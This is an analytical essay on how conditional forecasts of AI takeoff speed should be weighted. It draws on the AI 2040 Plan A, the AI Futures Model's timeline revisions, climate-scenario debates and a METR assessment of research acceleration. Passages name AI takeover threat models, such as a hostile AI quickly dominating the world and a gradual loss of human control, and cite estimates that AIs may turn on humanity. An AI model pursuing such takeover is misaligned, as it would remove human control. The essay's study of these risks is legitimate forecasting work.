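The condition also changes the probability of each takeoff speed. One of the survey's scenarios, named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, has a single hostile AI quickly become capable of dominating the world, so it can happen only if takeoff is fast. A respondent might give a fast takeoff a 30% chance and think that catastrophe follows 40% of fast takeoffs and 10% of slower ones. Out of 1,000 futures, 300 would have a fast takeoff, and 120 of those would end in catastrophe. The other 700 would have a slower takeoff, and 70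 of those would end in catastrophe. Given a catastrophe, the probability that takeoff was fast is therefore 120 out of 190, or 63%, up from 30%.

This respondent could assign most of their probability to fast-takeoff scenarios and still believe that takeoff will probably be slow. Reading the 63% as their probability of a fast takeoff would overstate that probability by a factor of two.

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, 2021) compares the best-known takeover scenarios, with speed as one of the variables. "Fast" here means a sudden jump in AI's abilities, much quicker than past progress would suggest. The scenario that depends on such a jump is often called "brain in a box". In it, one AI system improves so abruptly that it can overpower everyone before they respond.

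Most of the other scenarios they compare have no sudden jump. In Andrew Critch's "production web", for instance, companies automate more and more of their work, trade increasingly with one another and drift out of human control. This takes time, because firms throughout the economy have to adopt the technology before people lose control.

If a scenario can't happen without a fast takeoff, its probability given a slow one is zero, and the law of total probability reduces to P(S) = P(S | fast) × P(fast). The scenario therefore can't be more likely than a fast takeoff, however convincing its other details are. If a fast takeoff has a 30% chance, "brain in a box" has at most a 30% chance. The production web is limited in the opposite direction, becoming less likely as the chance of a fast takeoff rises. A rater who compares the two scenarios without stating a takeoff speed still has to assume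 something about it.

### A policy: *AI 2040* and Plan A

In the fourth kind of condition, people choose the takeoff speed. *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

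Plan A is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project presents the effects of adopting it as predictions. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the economy roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. These are conditional forecasts, P(effects | Plan A), so a critic can dispute them without having a view on whether the deal will happen. Mowshowitz, for example, finds the economic growth optimistic, though he agrees with another commentator that slower growth would hardly change the recommendation.

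It isn't always obvious what the authors are recommending and what they are predicting. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. The American president's decision to propose the deal is therefore an assumption, while China's agreement to it is meant to be plausible.

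The length of the slowdown is also partly a storytelling choice. In the plan, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches top human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two: the deal might collapse, a secret project might catch up, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups build dangerous AI. But Alexander also says that superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that the AIs of that time should have until 2100 if they need it to be sure superintelligence is safe. The year in the title is therefore not a forecast of how long takeoff would last under Plan A.

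Two sources differ slightly on how likely the authors think the condition is. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique by Friedman, reports that individual authors give it 3–15%. The difference may come from the words "or something like it", since a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one.

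The deal also has to last. Friedman reports the authors' estimate of a 48% chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. A member of the *AI 2040* team, replying to a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, puts the chance that it dissolves or degrades significantly by 2040 at about 50%. The two estimates agree well, because a 48% chance over ten years is about 6.3% a year if the risk is constant, or about 51% over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040.

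The chance that a Plan A is adopted and still working in 2040 is the chance of adoption multiplied by the chance that an adopted plan survives until then. The higher range gives 2.5% (5% × 50%) to 10% (20% × 50%), and Friedman's figures give 1.6% (3% × 52%) to 7.8% (15% × 52%). The exact events in the story are much less likely than either range.

These low figures matter less for the recommendation than for anyone using *AI 2040* to predict the 2030s, because its authors' estimates imply at least a 90% chance that the decade will go differently from the scenario.

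According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even given Plan A. He also thinks that, under current conditions, AIs are more likely than not to turn on humanity. If half of all deals failed and each failure brought back a 50% risk, failed deals alone would contribute a 25% risk (50% × 50%), which exceeds his 15%. His figure therefore makes sense only if "given Plan A" mostly means a deal that holds, or if a weakened deal is much safer than no deal. A reader who applied the 15% to every future in which the two governments sign any deal would probably understate the danger.

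Any forecast that depends on a policy is also ambiguous. A president deciding whether to adopt Plan A wants to know what adopting it would cause. An observer who learns that a president has adopted it also learns something about the world, for example that AI had become frightening enough to make the deal possible. The president and the observer can therefore reach different estimates.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a deal between governments and 20% with one. If it is easy, the risks are 5% and 1%. Governments sign in 18% of the hard futures, where there are alarming accidents, but in only 2% of the easy ones. Nine out of ten signed deals are therefore in hard futures, so the risk given a deal is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 18%. If governments signed in every future, the risk would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 ×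 1% = 10.5%. The 18% figure is right for an observer estimating the risk after hearing of a deal, but a president who doesn't yet know which kind of future this is needs the 10.5% figure.

Friedman argues that the conditions for signing the deal conflict with each other. China would want access to research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. He objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't take the necessary political change for granted. This is a strong argument that the deal is unlikely to be adopted, which the authors already accept. It is a weaker argument against their account of what would follow adoption, except where that account relies on governments staying as cooperative as they were at the signing.

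Another critic, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, disputed the conditional forecast itself. He argued that with millions of AIs at the level of top human experts, people would lose control whatever the rules were, and superintelligence would arrive within a few years. The team member replied that legal AI research would be tightly regulated and fully transparent, and that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. The team's best guess is that such a project has around a 10% chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. This reply addresses the risk of people cheating better than the risk of losing control of the AIs, which depends on whether the safeguards around them work.

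If the deal broke down, takeoff would be faster than it would have been without the deal. Kokotajlo points out in the interview that the world would have gone on making chips during the slowdown, so companies that resumed the race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had otherwise. The plan's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the signing, so that a broken deal leaves everyone roughly where they started.

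A rating of any event in the 2030s therefore has to cover at least three cases. If Plan A has a 10% chance of adoption and half of such deals fail, there is a 90% chance of no Plan A, a 5% chance of a deal that holds and a 5% chance of one that fails. Some of the fastest takeoffs may follow a failed deal, depending on whether the two governments actually destroy the data centres.

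## What a conditional rating omits when the baseline is wrong

Rating scenarios on the assumption of a fast takeoff doesn't show how likely they are in a slower one. A slower takeoff wouldn't make the ratings false, because they never applied to that case, but a reader who relied on them may have prepared for the wrong future. The size of that reader's mistake depends on how likely the other speeds are and how much each scenario's probability changes with speed.

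### A ranking that reverses

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that exactly one of three scenarios happens. In scenario X, one developer gains a decisive lead. In Y, people gradually lose control of AI. In Z, governments enforce a slowdown. "Fast", "medium" and "slow" describe how quickly takeoff would happen if nobody held it back, so Z is compatible with a fast takeoff.

| Takeoff speed | X: decisive lead | Y: gradual loss of control | Z: enforced slowdown |
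| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Slow | 10% | 40% | 50% |

A forecaster whose baseline is a fast takeoff publishes only the first row, in which X is the most likely scenario. Whether X is also the most likely overall depends on the chance of each speed. With an 80% chance of a fast takeoff, 15% of a medium one and 5% of a slow one, the overall probability of X is

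80% × 50% + 15% × 30% + 5% × 10% = 40% + 4.5% + 0.5% = 45%.

The same sum for all three scenarios, with two different sets of weights, gives these results:

| Chance of fast, medium and slow takeoff | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 26% | 38% | 36% |

With the first set of weights, the overall ranking is the same as the ranking for a fast takeoff. With the second, X falls from first place to last overall, although the numbers in the first row are unchanged. A reader who saw only that row could not tell that the overall ranking had changed.

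The reader can find out whether X is first without exact weights. X leads Y by 20 points in a fast takeoff but trails it by 10 in a medium one and by 30 in a slow one, so X is ahead of Y overall if 20 × P(fast) is greater than 10 × P(medium) + 30 × P(slow). If the chance of a fast takeoff is above 60%, X is ahead of Y even if all the remaining probability goes to a slow takeoff, and it is ahead of Z as well. If the chance is below one third, Y is ahead of X even if all the remaining probability goes to a medium takeoff. Between those values, the answer depends on how the rest is divided between medium and slow.

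### What a reader can work out from one rating

Usually the reader has only the first row and a rough idea of how likely the baseline is. That is still enough to put limits on the overall probability. In the law of total probability, the missing number is P(S | not B), the chance of the scenario if the baseline fails. It can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting in 0 gives the lowest possible value of P(S), and putting in 1 gives the highest:

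P(S | B) × P(B) ≤ P(S) ≤ P(S | B) × P(B) + 1 − P(B).

A forecast might rate event X as 50% likely given a fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff is 80% likely, the overall probability of X is between 40% and 60%. If a fast takeoff is only 20% likely, the overall probability is anywhere between 10% and 90%, so the rating barely constrains it.

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − P(B), no matter how carefully the forecaster chose the rating. Suppose another month of research leads the forecaster to raise the rating from 50% to 53%. If the baseline is 20% likely, both limits rise by 0.6 points and the gap stays at 80 points.

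These limits also show when a ranking holds regardless of how slower takeoffs end. With an 80% chance of a fast takeoff, the range for X (40% to 60%) overlaps with the range for Y (24% to 44%). If every slower takeoff ended in Y, Y would have a 44% chance and X only 40%. With a 20-point lead in the conditional ratings, X is sure to stay ahead of Y only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 1 / 1.2, or about 83%. With a 10-point lead, that chance would have to be above 1 / 1.1, or about 91%.

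Even without further numbers, a little knowledge about the other takeoff speeds narrows the range a lot. If a reader is confident that a decisive lead is no more likely in a slower takeoff than in a fast one, because rivals have more time to catch up, then P(S | not B) is at most 50%. With a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, the range for X shrinks from 10–90% to 10–50%.

### Errors that all the ratings share

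When forecasters judge several unrelated events separately, some of their mistakes usually cancel out, but mistakes about a shared baseline don't. In the first table, replacing a fast takeoff with a slow one changes X by −40 points, Y by +10 and Z by +30, all at once and for the same reason.

This matters to anyone who prepares for several events in the hope that at least some of the preparations will be useful. Suppose five events each have an 80% chance in a fast takeoff and a 30% chance in a slower one, and are independent once the speed is known. If a fast takeoff has a 50% chance, each event has an overall chance of 55%. Someone who treated the events as independent overall would put the chance that none of them happens at 0.45⁵, or about 2%. The true figure is about 8%, because a slower takeoff makes all five less likely together. The chance that all five happen is also higher, at about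 17% instead of 5%.

Agreement between raters has a similar weakness. If ten people assume a fast takeoff and all put X at about 50%, their agreement is some evidence that X would be about 50% likely in a fast takeoff. But they would have given the same answers even if takeoff were going to be slow, so their agreement is no evidence that it will be fast.

Asking the raters about takeoff speed itself helps only to the extent that they reach their answers independently. Suppose a reader thinks fast and slower takeoffs are equally likely, and each of five raters has a 70% chance of being right about which will happen. If the raters work independently and all five say "fast", the odds of a fast takeoff are (0.7 / 0.3) to the fifth power, or about 69 to 1, so the reader should be almost 99% sure of one. If all five took their answer from the same published forecast, which has a 70% chance of being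 right, the reader should be only 70% sure.

Real groups of experts fall somewhere between those two cases. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) collected experts' subjective assessments of future emissions. They mention group think and an inability to appreciate long-term processes as possible influences on the results. AI forecasters who read one another's work and use the same models also risk group think.

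### When the model behind the baseline is wrong

Forecasters often take the probability of a baseline from a model, and the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, study this problem for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. They point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. Write E for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

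P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. That is a thousand times the report's estimate, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

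A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is probably too low for the report. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main cases come from particle physics. A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk that it would turn the Earth into a different kind of matter at less than two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's around 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Most errors would be harmless, so the chance of a catastrophe is lower than 0.3%, but a full estimate of the risk has to include the chance that the argument is wrong.

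The argument had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a large danger, but it showed that experts could miss something important in a high-stakes argument.

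*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to how courts should treat dangerous experiments. It recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford, although any chain of human reasoning is far more likely than that to contain an error.

Takeoff forecasts differ from these cases because their probabilities are moderate. Ord and colleagues say that correcting for a possible flaw then matters much less, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. But this is true only if a flaw is very unlikely, as it might be in a well-tested part of physics. Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so a takeoff model is much more likely to be wrong in some way that matters.

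"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into theory, model and calculation, and a reader can check each part to judge how likely the argument is to be wrong. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

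Davidson's takeoff estimate, which divides a distance in effective compute by a speed, can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. The theory is that effective compute largely determines what AI can do. The model adds particular values, such as the four powers of ten between the start and end of takeoff. The calculation is the computer code that combines them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives the theory a 70% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance if the theory is, and the code a 98% chance of being correct. The whole argument then has a 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 55% chance of being sound.

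Suppose such a model gives a fast takeoff an 80% chance, and the reader would give it 30% if the model were wrong. The reader's probability for a fast takeoff is then 55% × 80% + 45% × 30%, or about 57%. This is just below the 60% that would guarantee X first place in the earlier example, but X still comes first unless at least 36 of the remaining 43 points go to a slow takeoff.

Takeoff could still be fast if the model is wrong. A reader who thought a fast takeoff 90% likely without the model would raise the 80% to about 85%. Ord and colleagues can tell the direction of the error only because they study probabilities close to zero, where almost any mistake means the true figure is higher than the estimate.

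Adding a second argument reduces the problem if the two arguments can fail separately. If two independent models each have a 45% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is about 20%. But if both measure progress in effective compute, they share a theory. If that theory has a 30% chance of being inadequate, the chance that all models based on it fail is at least 30%, however many forecasters build.

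A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, has better backup because each argument covers a failure of the one before. The physicists argued that any black holes the collider made would decay. In case that was wrong, they argued that stable black holes could not lose their electric charge, which would have made natural ones noticeable. In case both arguments failed, they used the survival of very dense stars to show that any such black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

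Model error can affect P(S | B) too. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Scenario Culture* that a model's results will differ from reality even if a scenario's assumptions come true exactly, and that the difference can be especially large for unusual scenarios. Their example is a model of a long power cut that assumes a weekend, which would be a poor guide to a power cut on a weekday. A forecaster who uses present-day data on companies and governments to predict their behaviour in a four-month takeoff extrapolates further than that.

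### When fixing a baseline helps

Still, forecasters have good reasons to fix a baseline. Two people who accept the first table but differ on which set of weights to use put X at 45% and 26%. If they compared only those totals, they might argue about how AI companies compete, when they disagree only about the speed of takeoff. Comparing their ratings for a fast takeoff would show that they agree about the companies.

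Forecasters can also agree on the overall probability of X while disagreeing about how it depends on takeoff speed. One forecaster might give X a 50% chance in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slower one, while another gives it 30% at any speed. If both think a fast takeoff is 50% likely, both put the overall probability of X at 30%. Evidence of a fast takeoff would end their agreement, because only the first forecaster would raise the estimate.

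The defence is strongest when a decision matters only if the baseline comes true. For example, one emergency plan might prevent 40 units of harm from X and another might prevent 40 units of harm from Y, with each working only in a fast takeoff. If X has a 50% chance given a fast takeoff and Y has a 30% chance, the first plan prevents 20 units on average in that scenario and the second prevents 12. The first is the better choice whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 80% or 20%. But if the first plan costs the equivalent of 10 units to prepare, the government also has to decide whether to prepare it at all. That decision depends on the probability of a fast takeoff, because the expected benefit is 16 units at 80% and only 4 at 20%.

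The comparison is fair only if the raters also imagine the same baseline, including the year takeoff starts. Otherwise, their ratings may differ for reasons unrelated to the scenario.

Someone also has to fill in the other rows for readers to use the ratings for more than the one question. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to write alternatives to *AI 2027* and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. Alternatives at other takeoff speeds, like those Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote for CFG, would help fill in the missing rows, though a story alone doesn't provide probabilities.

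### The climate precedent

Climate scientists have argued about the same problem for 25 years. In 2000, the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, with 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Six modelling teams developed them from four storylines about population, the economy and technology. Researchers could then estimate how much the climate would warm if emissions followed a given path. Such an estimate is a conditional forecast with emissions as the baseline.

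The IPCC declined to judge which path was likely. *The Main Characteristics of the Four SRES Storylines and Scenario Families* calls them all "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". In a later chapter, the IPCC also warned against inferring probabilities from the number of scenarios. If 20 of the 40 had shown high emissions, that would not have meant a 50% chance of them.

In May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it (Schneider, 2001, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*). Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic, one of whom was the lead author of the emissions report, replied in the same journal. They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001, *Identifying dangers in an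 uncertain climate*).

That same month, a study in *Science* showed how users can fill in probabilities they need but haven't been given. Wigley (2001) wanted a probability distribution for future warming, which required a probability for each emissions path. The panel had given none, so Wigley assumed that all 35 scenarios used in the study were equally likely, which was exactly the kind of counting the panel had warned against. Because the scenarios were unevenly spread, the resulting distribution of the warming influence on the climate was rather uneven.

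In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) accept that probabilities are powerful when a problem is well understood. But they think climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes. They fear that people will treat any published probability distribution as a fact about the future, and will believe whichever experts support their existing priorities.

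Lempert and colleagues instead start with a policy and ask which probabilities would make it the wrong choice. In the example with X, Y and Z, ministers deciding which scenario to prepare for first would not need to agree on the chance of a fast takeoff. Those who think it 70% likely and those who think it 90% likely would both put X first, because both estimates are above the 60% threshold. They would need to argue only with colleagues whose estimates were below it. Lempert and colleagues don't claim that this removes subjective judgement, since analysts still choose which models and policies to examine. They also concede that the traditional method is probably more useful when there are few chances to hedge against several dangers at once.

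It is hard to avoid probabilities completely, though. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite Britain's National Grid, which attached no probabilities to its 2014 energy scenarios but liked to think of them as equally plausible. This is a choice of weights, as is the equal treatment that planners in Wack's tradition recommend. Wheatcroft and colleagues add that an analyst who leaves out a scenario for being too unlikely has already judged its probability.

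The next generation of climate scenarios, the Representative Concentration Pathways, also came without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, assumes heavy fossil fuel use, a growing population, slow technological progress and no policies to cut emissions, so emissions eventually reach three times today's level. Many people came to call it "business as usual", treating one possible baseline as the expected one.

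Schneider's 2009 paper *The worst-case scenario* applied the phrase to the most fossil-intensive scenario in the panel's earlier set, even though he had himself complained that nobody had said how likely the scenarios were.

In January 2020, Hausfather and Peters urged people in *Emissions* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Three specialists in decision-making wrote in a reply that Hausfather and Peters considered warming of about 3°C by 2100 more plausible, and recommended giving all the emissions scenarios a single set of best-estimate probabilities.

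Climate researchers writing on the blog RealClimate (2020) were happy to drop the term "business as usual" but found the change "not very substantive". They are right about conditional estimates, such as a study's estimate of crop losses under RCP8.5, which stays the same however probable RCP8.5 is. But the change matters for any sentence that presents those losses as what will happen without new policies, and that may be the sentence policymakers remember.

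Others worried about how people would use a lower baseline. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) noted that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of the argument. That is a reason to present a lower baseline carefully, but it isn't evidence that the higher one is likely.

Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agree that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios, but they object to using a single set of probabilities because it can give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. Someone building flood defences that take years to plan and must last more than 50 years has to consider unlikely sea levels as well as likely ones. The three specialists recommend plans with early steps that leave later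 options open and warning signs for when to switch.

Emissions are difficult to forecast partly because they depend on human choices, which may change in response to the forecast. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004), Dessai and Hulme consider such behaviour largely unpredictable and suggest combining conditional probabilities with scenarios. In *Agreeing to disagree* (2009), Swart and Petersen review the panel's history and conclude that its working groups have legitimate reasons to treat uncertainty differently, because they study different kinds of problem. On this view, scientists can give probabilities for how the climate responds to a given amount of emissions without giving any for the emissions themselves.

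The speed of AI takeoff depends partly on technical facts, such as how much computing power the next advance requires, and partly on choices by companies and governments. The scenarios that follow also depend on both. A forecaster who refuses to give probabilities for human choices would therefore have to leave out much of P(S | B) along with P(B).

The advice to watch for warning signs is also harder to follow for AI takeoff than for sea-level rise. Sea levels rise over decades, so a city can measure them and still have time to build a higher wall. If takeoff lasts a year and a government needs two years to pass a law and set up an inspectorate, the government has to begin before it knows how fast takeoff will be, so it must act on an estimate.

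## How far forecasts of the baseline have moved

To weight a conditional rating, a reader needs P(B), the probability of the takeoff speed that the rating assumes. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is one detailed public source for such a probability. With that release, the group made its central dates several years later. It reversed most of that change within the next eight months, and moved the dates still earlier in November 2026.

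### How the AI Futures Model produces a date and a speed

The model simulates progress at the leading AI company in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The original version starts from the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the longest tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would have, which determines how much effective compute AI needs to reach that level. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows, given the company's chips, its staff and the help its researchers already get from AI.

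The second stage runs from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and concerns what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when AC arrives, or if its taste improves quickly. Its length also depends on how much automating coding speeds up research, since a company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for computing power to run its experiments.

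The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself without human researchers. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas also become harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months, and even an endless series would finish within 20 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, five take about 45 months.

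The group's 2025 takeoff model had a ratio of roughly 0.7 at its median settings. In the December model, the median was 1.2, counting only improvements in taste. The uncertainty around that median was large. Doublings sped up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they sped up at least as sharply as in the 2025 model. The simulated takeoffs are faster than these ratios alone would make them, because computing power and coding ability also grow.

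Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Each forecaster therefore gives a probability distribution for each uncertain input. The computer draws one value from each distribution, simulates the whole course of development, records when each milestone arrives, then repeats this with new values. Over many runs, the results form a distribution of dates for each milestone and, from the gaps between milestones within each run, a distribution of takeoff speeds.

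The forecast depends on whether the computer draws the inputs independently. In a toy version, AC is either 3 or 6 powers of ten of effective compute away, and progress is either 1 or 2 powers of ten a year. If the four combinations are equally likely, AC takes 1.5, 3, 3 or 6 years, so half the probability is on 3 years. If a short distance always goes with fast progress and a long distance with slow progress, the only possible answers are 1.5 and 6 years.

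The real model links some of its inputs in this way. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in the 2025 model, twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right. He suspects that if AC arrives late, companies will have built up so many chips that takeoff could be extremely fast.

The forecasters then adjust the model's results by hand. In December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of less than a year between AC and superintelligence with Lifland's settings, and he raised this to 30%. He raised the chance of less than three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Using the 60% as P(B) means relying on Lifland's judgement for 17 of those percentage points.

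### The shape of the curve

Before the December release, the blogger titotal had criticised the type of curve used in the group's 2025 timelines model. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. This is true whether AI can currently do one-minute tasks or eight-hour tasks, so the forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today. With a constant four-month doubling time, AI would need about nine doublings, or three years, to get from one-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks.

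The authors defend an accelerating curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it only partly answers the criticism because it isn't evidence that the bend has started or that 10% per doubling is the right amount.

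The choice of curve changes the dates a lot. At Lifland's median settings, the 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the accelerating curve and in September 2028 with constant doubling. At Kokotajlo's settings, the December model predicted AC in 2029 with an accelerating curve and in 2034 without one. Assuming a doubling time of about four months, in line with recent data, would move the 2034 date to 2030.

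The December model changed much besides the curve. At Lifland's median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. The group attributes about two of those years to AI helping less with research before it fully automates coding. It attributes roughly one year each to new estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and treating computing power for experiments as a limit.

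Part of this shift came from correcting mistakes. The old model inadvertently assumed that software progress never gets harder, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Trying more input values would not have exposed either fault, because every run used the same formulas. The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

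The 2025 model gave Lifland a median of December 2028, but he published 2030 to allow for errors he couldn't identify. When the new model came out, he thought 2030 looked better than the earlier date, and he again added time for unknown mistakes. Evidence from 2026 then moved the forecast earlier.

### The revisions from 2024 to 2026

The group has changed milestones as well as dates, so its forecasts don't form a single series. For the earliest figures, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander suggested there that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. These are the medians that the forecasters gave after adjusting for factors outside their models:

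| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecaster | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | SAR | Kokotajlo | 2031 |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | November 2027 |
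| August 2026 | AC | Halstead | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | AC | Lifland | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors | Likely in 2027 |

Between December 2025 and August 2026, the AC median moved at least two years earlier for Kokotajlo and about two and a half years earlier for Lifland. Most of that change came in an April update, since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August change as slight. The group also made its no-slowdown condition explicit in August, so some of that month's change may reflect the clearer condition instead of new evidence.

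The August update added two more ways to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author weighted the three methods, and the model combined them. The group also published a simpler calculation, in which the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for AC. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

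The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, while METR's study of developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, figures METR warned were probably too low. Using 4 instead of 2 puts the forecast arrival of AC around September 2027, and using 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, puts it around April 2030.

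All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that AC requires, so their agreement is little evidence about whether the model is right about how much AI speeds up AI research. The next surprise came from that part of the model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they conducted about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

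METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

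METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, a figure METR called very uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range gives about 1.2 to 2.6 times the old rate.

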